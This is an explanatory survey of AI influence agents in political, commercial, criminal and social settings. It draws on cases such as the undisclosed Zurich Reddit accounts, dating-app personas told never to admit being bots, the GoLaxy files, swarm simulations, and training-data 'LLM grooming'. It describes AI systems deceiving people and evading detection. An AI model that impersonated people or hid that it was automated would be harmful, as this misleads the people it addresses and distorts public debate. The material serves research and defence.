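# Harms from AI agents that persuade and influence people: politics, commerce, crime and social life

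## How influence agents work and what they are used for

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce fluent language, with a memory and tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a social media account. An influence agent is an AI agent that someone has given the goal of changing what people believe or do, and that works with little human direction. The goal may be to win a vote, sell a product, obtain a bank transfer or keep a lonely person talking to the agent. Researchers disagree about which of these uses does the most harm.

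Organised persuasion online is older than influence agents. According to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), it used to be limited because automated accounts were repetitive and poor at conversation, while human operators wrote plausible messages slowly and at high cost. Language models ease both limits. With memory and platform accounts, an agent can also use one persona (an invented or copied identity through which it speaks) to return to the same people for weeks. Agents can also do more than talk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may pose a greater risk of manipulation because they can research a target, buy things and deal with third parties. For example, an agent could send its target a present or blackmail them.

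Some AI systems persuade people without being influence agents. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anybody meant them to. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that it was sentient. Google had not set LaMDA the goal of convincing people of this, so it was not an influence agent. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that originated at Microsoft, comes closer. Its designers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation, and keeping people talking changes what they do, even if the designers have no particular belief in mind. In an in-house study, Xiaoice reached 23 turns per session, against nine in text chats between people.

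### The working loop

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares a persuading AI system to a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature of a house, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off to keep the two close. In Rosenberg's comparison, the person is the house and a sponsor's objective is the setting. The system tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Before this cycle starts, somebody has to set the goal, choose the people and contact them.

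Two deployments on real people show most of these steps. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released, in *How Far Did They Go?* The other deployment was on a network of more than 20 dating apps from a China-based studio, where more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the network in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on misuse that its investigators had disrupted.

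A person or a firm sets the goal, which can steer the system only if it takes a form the system can check. On r/ChangeMyView, that form was the delta, a mark users award to a comment that has changed their mind. The dating studio could count money, because messages and matches used up a quota and users paid for refills with in-app coins.

To choose targets, operators sort people by how useful they are or how easy they are to persuade. In one arm of the Reddit experiment, separate language models inferred each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. Political operators use more data. Anthropic describes a network that scraped over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic linked the network to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK.

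First contact usually depends on a persona and a plausible reason to speak. The Reddit accounts could start conversations easily because everyone who posts on the forum is asking for replies. The dating personas appeared in the same feed as real people, at a ratio of about three to one, and the apps fabricated likes and profile visitors to draw users in. When nobody has invited contact, operators spend time making accounts look established. A Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian politics ran about a thousand fake accounts, each with a "warm-up" routine to make it pass for a real user before it posted anything political.

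In conversation, an influence agent has to choose what to say. For each Reddit post, the Zurich team's software generated sixteen candidate replies, used another language model to rank them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay so that the timing would not reveal that the account was automated. In a longer exchange, an agent can also ask questions. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that a language model can store the answers and hold back an argument until it has learned enough to present it well.

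Influence agents can measure people's responses simply by counting clicks, replies or deltas. The software behind the dating apps tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The MEK-linked network analysed roughly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. Rosenberg expects much richer signals from augmented-reality glasses, which overlay computer-generated objects on the wearer's view and could record gaze, pupil size and tone of voice.

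Influence agents can adjust their approach as the target reacts. In Rosenberg's thought experiment, a man in a coffeehouse wants a new car, and his glasses show him two simulated customers at the next table chatting about the one they have just bought. They move on to performance if his attention rises when they mention the engine, and they drop the sound system if his attention fades when they praise it. The documented cases adjusted more crudely. The Zurich team trained one of its models on older comments that had earned deltas, so past successes shaped later replies. But its accounts left 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, which suggests that nearly every encounter was a single reply with no second attempt. The dating personas held long conversations and could adapt their wording to the user, but their instructions moved them through a fixed sequence of stages.

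### Fair persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The same loop can deliver an honest argument or a threat, and Jones and Bergen's definitions separate the two. Influence, their broadest term, covers any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion, which may be fair or unfair, is influence that appeals to a person's thinking in a way the person could in principle resist.

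Fair persuasion, which Jones and Bergen call rational persuasion, works through openly stated reasons and evidence. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. GPT-4 had been instructed to reduce the participant's belief. It agreed that the fuel burns too cool to melt steel, then explained that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, far below its melting point. The participant could check that claim and say afterwards why it had changed their mind.

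Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement rather than by giving them reasons, as fair persuasion does. One technique that Rosenberg wants regulators to outlaw is blending a few of a customer's features into the face of an on-screen salesperson, since people tend to trust faces that resemble their own. The salesperson need not say anything false. The resemblance works only if the customer doesn't notice it, and it has no bearing on whether the product is good.

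Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. The Reddit accounts deceived readers whenever they claimed a personal history. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 of the comments (42.9%) were written in the first person as someone with a particular social, professional or personal background. Some of these invoked professional authority or personal trauma, neither of which a language model has.

Coercion threatens people with harm if they refuse, rather than trying to change their reasoning. For example, a criminal may use AI to produce a fake intimate image of someone and threaten to release it unless the victim pays. The victim may understand the situation perfectly and still give in. Jones and Bergen therefore treat coercion as a more direct kind of influence, separate from persuasion. An agent that makes such threats is still an influence agent because it tries to change what people do.

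These kinds of influence are hard to tell apart in practice. An agent that picks only the true facts that favour its side may be arguing or manipulating, and Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line separates the two. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A single message can also combine more than one kind. In the Reddit data, 74.8% of comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research and 42.9% claimed a false identity, so at least one in six did both. A reader persuaded by such a comment might not be able to say which part persuaded them.

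### Four degrees of autonomy

Systems differ in how much they do without a person. In the least automated ones, a model drafts text and a human decides everything else. Anthropic traced one such arrangement to Bangui, in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator supplied topics and talking points and had Claude turn them into scripts, posts and staff contracts for a local radio station. By the strict definition, this was a writing tool that a propagandist used, not an influence agent. The same is true of many of the cases described in reports on "AI influence".

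In a fixed pipeline, the operator writes a program once and lets it run. One man in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh used a script named "fake_news_3.py" to request fabricated Bengali news from Claude in batches, each with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The output passed through cloud folders and became audio and video, which a second script queued for YouTube well in advance. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. It needed very little supervision, but Anthropic's account includes no step in which the audience's reaction changed the next batch.

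At the third degree, the system holds conversations unaided. The dating personas sent or answered about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or around 90 for each person they talked to. They were instructed never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The studio paid gig workers to do what the model could not, which was to appear on live video and follow users back on social media, so that the apps would seem authentic. The MEK-linked network also had Claude impersonate a real activist. Claude read roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copied his style and held live political discussions with his contacts, who to Anthropic's knowledge did not realise that AI was involved.

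The highest degree is an agent that receives only a goal and plans the campaign itself. In none of the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes did a model do this from start to finish. Iranian state institutions had Claude write campaign plans and doctrine manuals, but people commissioned them and carried them out. The evidence for full planning comes from simulations. In *IO Factory*, a "manager" agent receives summaries of how a campaign is going and sends private guidance to "operator" agents, which post on a simulated social network. The campaign passes through ten phases:

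- reconnaissance, narrative design and the setting up of accounts;
- content production, then "laundering", in which accounts relay one another's material to obscure where it came from;
- integration into ordinary conversations, amplification, and a quiet period in which the audience absorbs the message;
- adaptation, in which the manager may send the campaign back to an earlier phase, and a final evaluation.

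Olejnik and colleagues compared 13 pairs of runs, each with 10,000 simulated civilians, with and without 1,000 software operators. When the goal was to lower trust in public institutions, trust fell 0.336 points more with the operators present, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers wrote the formula that determined how far each message could move a civilian. It multiplied factors such as the message's persuasiveness, as judged by another model, and the civilian's trust in its source. The figure therefore does not estimate the effect on a human public, as the researchers themselves stress. They also set the order of the phases in advance, so the manager planned within a framework that people had built.

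*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) reports a simulation in which simply telling agents which others shared their goal produced almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote. This suggests that the operator of a swarm, a group of agents with lasting identities that work towards one goal, would not have to direct each member.

More autonomy does not always mean more harm. Anthropic makes this point about the hacking cases in the same report: autonomy increases speed and scale and cuts costs, but humans directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. People also chose the targets and reviewed the results themselves. The report's influence cases look similar. The material that reached the largest real audiences was carried by state media outlets, with Claude doing a sub-editor's work in a newsroom run by people. Autonomy mainly changes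 who can afford to attempt an influence operation and how many people one operator can address individually.

### Four settings

The uses of influence agents fall into four broad settings, according to what the agent is trying to get from the people it addresses.

| | Political | Commercial | Criminal | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Votes, support for a policy, or a changed sense of what most people think | A purchase, a subscription or a higher price | Money, passwords or compromising material | Trust, attachment or continued use |
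| **Target audience** | Voters, activists, officials, communities abroad | Anyone able to buy, above all people close to a decision | People whom the operator can charm, frighten or rush; staff who can authorise payments | People looking for company, advice or romance |
| **What counts as success** | Changed opinions or votes, though operators often count views and likes | Sales that would not have happened otherwise | A completed payment or handover | Long conversations and frequent returns |
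| **Typical harm** | Distorted debate, smears, a false picture of public opinion | Overpayment, unwanted purchases, advice that favours a sponsor | Financial loss, extortion, distress | Dependence, reinforced delusions, dangerous acts |
| **Who bears it** | The electorate, including people who never saw a message, and the targets of smears | Buyers, often in small amounts each, and honest competitors | The victim, and sometimes an employer, a bank or relatives | The user, then family and friends |

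The bottom row partly explains why the settings are hard to rank. A fraud victim can usually say how much money they lost, but a buyer who paid slightly too much may never find out, and a voter cannot identify their own share of the damage from a dishonest campaign.

Real cases often belong to two settings. The dating apps took money by deceit, which puts them under crime, but they offered companionship, and some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. A user could lose both money and a relationship that had come to matter. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, belongs to both commerce and politics. According to Anthropic, it used Claude to fill about 70 fabricated news websites, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. This pattern fits a firm that sells influence to whoever pays. The agency's motive was commercial,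 but the sites carried political propaganda, though they did not find many readers. The case is political if it is classified by what the agent is used to get from its audience.

This kind of overlap is likely because the same technology is used in each setting. Burtell and Woodside anticipated this in 2023 with a hypothetical romantic chatbot. When its user says he is hungry, the chatbot recommends a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned. The same chatbot could ask him what he thought of a televised debate, then steer the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. Its owner would only have to change its objective to switch from advertising to political persuasion.

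Anthropic's report describes a real and much simpler example from Kenya. A single operator used Claude to write political posts for X (formerly Twitter) in batches of 50. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told the model to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 general election. Under a marketing persona, the same operator reused the template word for word for Kenyan retail brands, turning a promotional announcement into a string of seemingly independent posts with a link in every fifth one.

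This case involved the lowest degree of autonomy, since the operator had decided on every message before using Claude. Claude contributed volume and the appearance of authenticity, which are as useful for promoting a shop as for promoting a minister. A safeguard that screens for political content would catch the operator's political work but miss the commercial work, although both relied on the same deception of one operator posing as many people.

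The operation achieved little politically. Anthropic found that it had failed to reach or influence real people, and placed it in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest of six categories that rate an influence operation by how far its content spreads beyond the community where it started. Anthropic gives no corresponding figure for the retail posts, so it is unclear from this case whether the template worked any better on shoppers than on voters.

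## The case that agents will transform political influence

The Kenyan operator reached almost nobody, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect agents to make far more ambitious operations possible. Their article in *Science*, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, has 22 authors from fields including computer science, psychology and political science. It draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment. Its central claim is that the danger comes from agents working in groups, because a group can imitate a whole public rather than just one person.

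They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- The agents keep the same identities over time and remember past exchanges.
- They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can work on more than one platform.

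Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) met few of these conditions. They repeated fixed messages on a schedule so that a platform's algorithms would treat a topic as popular. The Kenyan operation did not meet all of them either, because a person chose the talking points for every batch.

Schroeder and colleagues illustrate the limits of human operators with the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They say human operators are expensive and slow, and have few chances to test and revise their work. Much of their case depends on whether these limits explain the campaign's result.

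### What a swarm could do

In their account, five advances make swarms possible, one of which is in coordination. A single operator could run thousands of personas, with each agent responding to events around it and periodically synchronising with a central program. Large groups of agents may also develop their own norms and abandon their designers' constraints, so a swarm could depart from its operator's plan.

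Agents can also map a social network, pick out the communities most open to a message and write appeals that fit what each community already believes. Mimicking ordinary users then helps them stay in those communities undetected. Platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, such as identical text or simultaneous posting. Agents with realistic photographs, local slang and irregular hours would be harder to detect this way.

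The fourth advance is self-optimisation. A swarm could run millions of A/B tests, showing different people different versions of a message and keeping the more successful one. Schroeder and colleagues add that the swarm must receive enough signals, which is hard in politics because people vote rarely and in secret. Replies and shares arrive within minutes, so the tests would show much more about what gets a response than about what changes a vote.

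Finally, agents do not tire. A human team moves on after a campaign, but a swarm of agents could stay in a community for years and gradually change its vocabulary, its symbols and its sense of who belongs.

### Synthetic consensus

The first harm Schroeder and colleagues expect is synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement that one operator creates with many accounts. A swarm of these accounts could introduce the same claim into communities that normally disagree, phrase it to suit each one and add likes to make it look popular. Someone who followed several of these communities would see apparently unconnected people reaching the same conclusion. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. If so, the operator could change people's opinions without winning an argument.

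Synthetic consensus would also make crowds less informative. The average of many people's judgements can be more accurate than an expert's. This effect, known as the wisdom of crowds, depends on the judgements being independent, so that people's mistakes tend to cancel out. The article doesn't quantify this point, but a standard result in statistics does.

Suppose a resident wants to know how well a new bus service works and reads n opinions about it. Each opinion misses the truth by some error. The errors have a variance of σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and any two of them have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To get the variance of the average, we add up the covariances of all n² pairs of opinions and divide by n². In n of these pairs an opinion is paired with itself and contributes σ². Each of the other n(n − 1) pairs contributes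 rσ². The result is:

variance of the average = σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

With 100 independent opinions, r is 0 and the variance of the average is only 1% of σ². If r is 0.2, the bracket becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, which is about the variance that five independent opinions would give, since 1/0.208 is 4.8. Adding more opinions hardly helps because the bracket can never fall below r, so even a million opinions with this correlation carry no more information than five independent ones. A resident who took the hundred opinions to be independent would underestimate the typical error by a factor of about 4.5.

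People's opinions already correlate because they read the same news and listen to each other. A swarm increases the correlation and hides the increase by giving its accounts different names, life stories and ways of writing. If readers knew that one operator ran 50 accounts, they could count them as one voice.

The formula covers only random error, and a swarm would also add bias. If 80 residents give the bus service an average of 5 out of 10 and 20 agents give it 9, the visible average is 5.8. Reading more comments with the same mix of residents and agents will not bring the average back to 5. Real readers do not simply average what strangers tell them, so experiments have to establish how much the agents would change readers' opinions.

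An operator could also use the same skill at tailoring messages to drive communities apart. Each group would get its own version of events, in its own language and with its own emotional cues, until the groups no longer shared enough facts to reach a compromise. Schroeder and colleagues expect the people whom the agents contact to pass these stories on to others.

### Harms that do not require persuading voters

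Some of the harms in the article, most clearly harassment, would occur even if no voter changed their mind. Thousands of personas could send a journalist, dissident or academic abuse tailored to that person, and adjust it to their replies. The abuse would look like a spontaneous public reaction, and the target might leave public life before the platform's staff worked out that it was not. The operator would then have silenced a critic, and everyone who relied on that critic would have lost a source.

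An operator may also influence what later AI models tell their users by filling the web with fabricated articles, because developers train large language models (LLMs) on text from the web. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network as a current example. They infer that the network's articles are meant mainly for the software that collects training data, because the network copies them across hundreds of domains, yet its sites are awkward to use and have few visitors.

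The inference is plausible, although low traffic alone would be weak evidence for it, since propaganda sites that failed to find readers would also have low traffic. The mass duplication and poor design are harder to explain as a failure to find readers. They show what the operators probably intended, but it would take tests of the models to show whether it worked. If it does work, measures of reach will miss the effect. An operation with almost no human readers would score very low on the Breakout Scale but could still affect people who put questions to a chatbot years later.

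The broadest harm is a loss of trust. Once people learn that machines may write much of what they read online, they have reason to doubt genuine speakers too, and anyone can dismiss an opponent as a bot. Some operators may welcome exposure, since news of a swarm can cause as much confusion as the swarm itself. Schroeder and colleagues expect some users to retreat into private groups, which are often safer and better moderated but expose people to fewer opposing views. Others may rely on follower counts, verification badges and fame to decide whom to believe. Celebrities and politicians would then get more attention, and ordinary people would find it harder to be heard.

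At the extreme, a swarm could spread doubts about election commissions, courts and statistics offices for months. The public might then accept a government postponing an election or rejecting a certified result, especially if deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) showed invented civic leaders endorsing the move. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because the doubts must spread, people must believe them, and politicians must be ready to exploit them.

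### A simulated swarm

Researchers at the University of Southern California and two other universities tested whether agents would coordinate without a script. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, they simulated X with 50 accounts, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of these agents were told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the forty sympathised with the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

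Each run lasted 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share or follow. The experiment had three versions, each run three times. In the first, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed three tactics, which a separate agent merged into a ranked list of five.

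| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates** | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| **Similarity between the texts of posts (maximum 1)** | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| **Overlap in the posts they re-shared (maximum 1)** | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| **All original posts that carried the hashtag** | 42% | 47% | 54% | – |
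| **Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary agents** | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
| **Comments per campaign post by ordinary agents** | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | – |

The campaigners supported one another before they knew they had teammates. About 82% of their re-shares went to teammates, compared with about 18% expected by chance, since each campaigner had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts. The secret hashtag probably helped by marking their posts. When the agents knew their teammates, they often said they re-shared a post because it supported a teammate or had already done well.

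The researchers write in the main text that they gave the agents no coordination guidelines, but in the appendix they describe the prompt for the second version as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the rise from 82% to 96% may therefore come from agents following these instructions. The version with only a shared goal is better evidence of unscripted coordination.

More than 80% of sympathetic agents in the simulated audience had adopted the hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts, while opponents needed more exposure. Better coordination increased re-shares but not comments, and the ordinary agents who responded were no more diverse. The researchers warn that using a hashtag is not the same as endorsing the campaign.

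The campaigners' posts resembled one another far more than ordinary agents' posts did, and they became slightly more alike as coordination increased. Detectors look for this kind of similarity, so the result counts against the idea that swarms will vary their style to avoid detection. However, nobody had told the agents to avoid detection, and an operator who cared about it could instruct them to write differently from one another or give them different models.

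The simulation differs greatly from a real platform. The campaign controlled a fifth of all accounts, a larger share than any operator could expect on a large social network. The same model played both the persuaders and their audience. Half of the posts recommended to each agent came from accounts it followed and the rest were chosen at random, whereas commercial platforms try to predict what will hold a user's attention. With three runs of each version, the researchers had too little data to test whether many of the differences were statistically significant. Their results suggest that coordination will not be a serious obstacle to building a swarm, but we cannot infer from them how a human public would respond.

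### GoLaxy's plans and what it did

The best view of an organisation trying to build something like a swarm comes from the internal files of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson released the files through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. An employee unhappy with wages and working conditions appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

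The files describe a product called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes its four parts, based on an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation. The table draws on The Online Citizen and The New York Times to compare what GoLaxy planned or advertised for each part with the work that the files record or that researchers have traced to it.

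| Part of the system | Planned or advertised | Recorded or traced |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring debate** | Daily tracking of events, popular narratives and the political stance of major accounts | A report on one week of Taiwan's 2023 election campaign, covering 634,448 items of online content |
| **Identifying targets** | Sorting people named in at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective", with at least 1,000 key people in each group | 170 files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records; about 3,000 key actors picked out from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users |
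| **Creating content** | At least 100 personas able to converse in Mandarin, Hoklo (Taiwanese) and English across ten scripted scenarios | Recommended messages, in December 2023, for exploiting divisions in Taiwanese opinion |
| **Distributing it** | Hundreds of humanlike accounts that post, comment and repost automatically from one dashboard | Fake Facebook accounts that promoted Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy; posts that played down opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law; four accounts that Doublethink Lab attributes to the company |

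The right-hand column is strongest on data collection and weakest on conversation. Goldstein and Benson nevertheless write, in The Salt Lake Tribune's reprint of *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), that GoLaxy has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and that AI propaganda is now operational and sophisticated. They acknowledge that the files contain no specific examples of the AI conversations they describe. New York Times reporters were more cautious, saying they could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically, or how effective its campaigns had been.

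The age and purpose of the files support the cautious reading. Most of the files with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong work concerned a law passed in 2020, before language models could reliably hold a political conversation, so the AI probably sorted accounts more than it talked to people. Some of the files also seem to be pitches to senior figures at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which gave the company a reason to exaggerate. It claimed that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects". The Covid campaign is a reason to doubt such claims, because public opposition grew until the government dropped the policy that GoLaxy had been defending.

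GoLaxy denies building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denies doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. After reporters contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from its website.

GoLaxy's files also show that creating convincing accounts in bulk without alerting the platforms remained a bottleneck, a problem to which Schroeder and colleagues give little attention. The company relied on a laborious routine that involved foreign phone numbers, disguised internet addresses and a separate device for each cluster of accounts. Language models make text easy to produce, but an operator still needs phones and accounts with a history of ordinary use.

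In *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that sell services for monitoring and steering public opinion, mainly to customers in China. A 2016 directive required government units at every level to respond quickly to online criticism, and courts, hospitals and tax offices now buy these services. Most products still help staff post comments by assigning tasks and handing out talking points, and fully autonomous systems seem to be largely in testing. Ohlberg expects generative AI to matter most abroad, where Chinese operators have lacked people with good foreign-language skills. But products designed for China may work less well in other countries, where operators generally cannot censor opposing voices as they can at home.

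More recent evidence from Taiwan fits this mixture of people and software. Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab examined suspicious accounts in October and November 2026, before the island's local elections. According to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), some had spent months posting provocative AI-generated images on Instagram before they introduced politics on Threads, showing the patience that Schroeder and colleagues predicted. Other accounts posted during office hours, which suggests that employees ran them. GoLaxy had explored tailoring messages to people with specific views, but the researchers found no evidence that these accounts did so.

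### Conditions, civic uses and defences

Schroeder and colleagues treat these harms as conditional, and expect the worst effects where algorithms reward coordinated messages, nobody can check who is behind an account and platforms earn more from engagement than from authenticity. Most large social networks meet these conditions today. Some trends may limit the harm, including greater scepticism towards unverified content and renewed demand for accountable journalism. Platforms also have a reason to act, because users who can no longer find human conversation may leave. Schroeder and colleagues predict that platforms will aim for a level of manipulation that keeps users engaged, rather than try to eliminate it.

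The same technology could strengthen democratic participation. A person who lacks the time or language skills to take part in a public consultation could use a personal AI to follow the debate and put their views into words. Schroeder and colleagues consider this potentially beneficial if the tool is open about what it is and does not impersonate anyone. Even honest use could make people's contributions less independent. If thousands of residents asked the same model to help them write to the council, the letters would come from real people but might share the model's arguments and mistakes, which would raise r in the formula above.

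They think benevolent swarms would probably not cancel out malicious ones. Outrage, fear and group loyalty tend to attract attention online, and people who refuse to deceive or impersonate others give up the methods that make a malicious swarm effective.

Their proposed defences therefore aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, though they do not expect to prevent it entirely. Platforms would monitor continuously for suspicious coordination and undergo public audits. The detectors would judge behaviour rather than content, so nobody would have to decide what is true. But genuine protest movements also post in sudden bursts, and operators can train agents to imitate those movements. Users could have an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm, though a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents' posts hidden.

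Stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person would raise costs further. But millions of people have no identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest systems that verify a user without revealing their name. They are most wary of their own proposal for defensive agents that answer propaganda with clearly labelled counter-messages, because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent. They would allow the agents only under independent oversight and with public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

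They also want an international network of researchers to publish verified reports of incidents, and measures to make manipulation less profitable. Advertisers and app stores could drop platforms that fail to comply, and platforms could stop paying for fake engagement. These measures would hurt firms that rely on advertising or sell followers, but would have less effect on a company like GoLaxy, whose market, according to Ohlberg, depends on steady demand from Chinese government offices.

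## The case that political harm will stay limited

Several researchers who study media and elections doubt that cheaper and more convincing propaganda will reach more people and change more minds. The prediction that swarms will transform politics assumes that it will. The researchers argue that false content was already cheap, that people have little attention to spare for more of it, that most people who read it went looking for it, and that settled political views hardly change. These arguments are partly independent, because even if AI made false content far cheaper, an operator would still need to reach people and change their views.

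### Cheap content and scarce attention

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined the claim about cost in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The two Princeton computer scientists reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded in that year's elections worldwide. They saw no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the best-known fakes was a phone message in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. It was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it.

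These are costs per item, which matters a great deal for influence agents because an impersonator can record one message for any number of phones but cannot hold a separate conversation with everyone who picks up. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), the fullest early statement of the sceptical case, mentions in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation, but sets the idea aside as entirely speculative. Software has since held such conversations, in the cases of the dating personas and the impersonated Iranian activist, but neither case shows that it can change many people's politics.

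The argument about attention applies more directly to agents. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that a false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and people can only look at so much. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that distribution is the bottleneck, because AI makes it easier to produce a story but not to get it in front of people. Agents can now do some of the distribution. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that agents had opened networks of fake accounts on their own, although the campaigns were crude. Agents still have to find readers for such accounts, because a new account starts with none.

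One way around this problem is to get the AI tools that people already use to repeat a lie. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The incident is good evidence that this can happen, but its effect would depend on how many voters asked the tools about the claims.

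*Generative Propaganda* (2025) shares some of the sceptics' doubts but disputes their explanation. It examines how influencers, political consultants and other creators use AI. They tend to use it in obvious or flattering ways, because a hidden smear could bring a lawsuit or ruin their reputation. Whether their content catches on also depends heavily on social context. If so, the main limits on harm are legal and social, and cost and quality explain little. Such limits would restrain a domestic consultant more than a foreign operator, whom local courts and voters can hardly punish.

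### Demand and settled views

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, very active group reads most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find in many countries but are more popular in the more corrupt ones. If demand is the limit, extra false stories compete for the same readers. Demand would also explain why clumsy fakes can succeed. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people are less critical of a story that fits their worldview, so its maker has little need for sophisticated tools.

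Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that misleading content is so rare that AI would have to increase the appeal of such content 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance in favour of misinformation. That range follows if misleading content makes up roughly 1% to 5% of what people consume. But this is a demanding test of harm, because a smear can end a candidate's career even if it makes up a tiny share of what voters read that month.

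The argument from demand is also stronger for false news than for agents that join a community and talk about other things first. The accounts in Taiwan posted images for months before turning to politics, a method suited to people who had not gone looking for propaganda, but it is unknown whether it worked on them.

The evidence that political views are hard to move comes mainly from campaign advertising. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews this evidence. Candidates and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, but studies of such spending usually find very small effects. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections estimated an average effect on vote choice of zero. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements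 from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates.

Simon and Altay explain these results by the way people vote. Many acquire a party loyalty early in life and judge new information by it. Learning something new usually changes their beliefs only a little, and the change rarely lasts or affects their behaviour. Fact-checks, for example, reliably correct false beliefs about a politician but barely change how people feel about that politician. The explanation fits general elections, where voters can learn most of what they need from a party label, but is less convincing for a referendum on an unfamiliar question.

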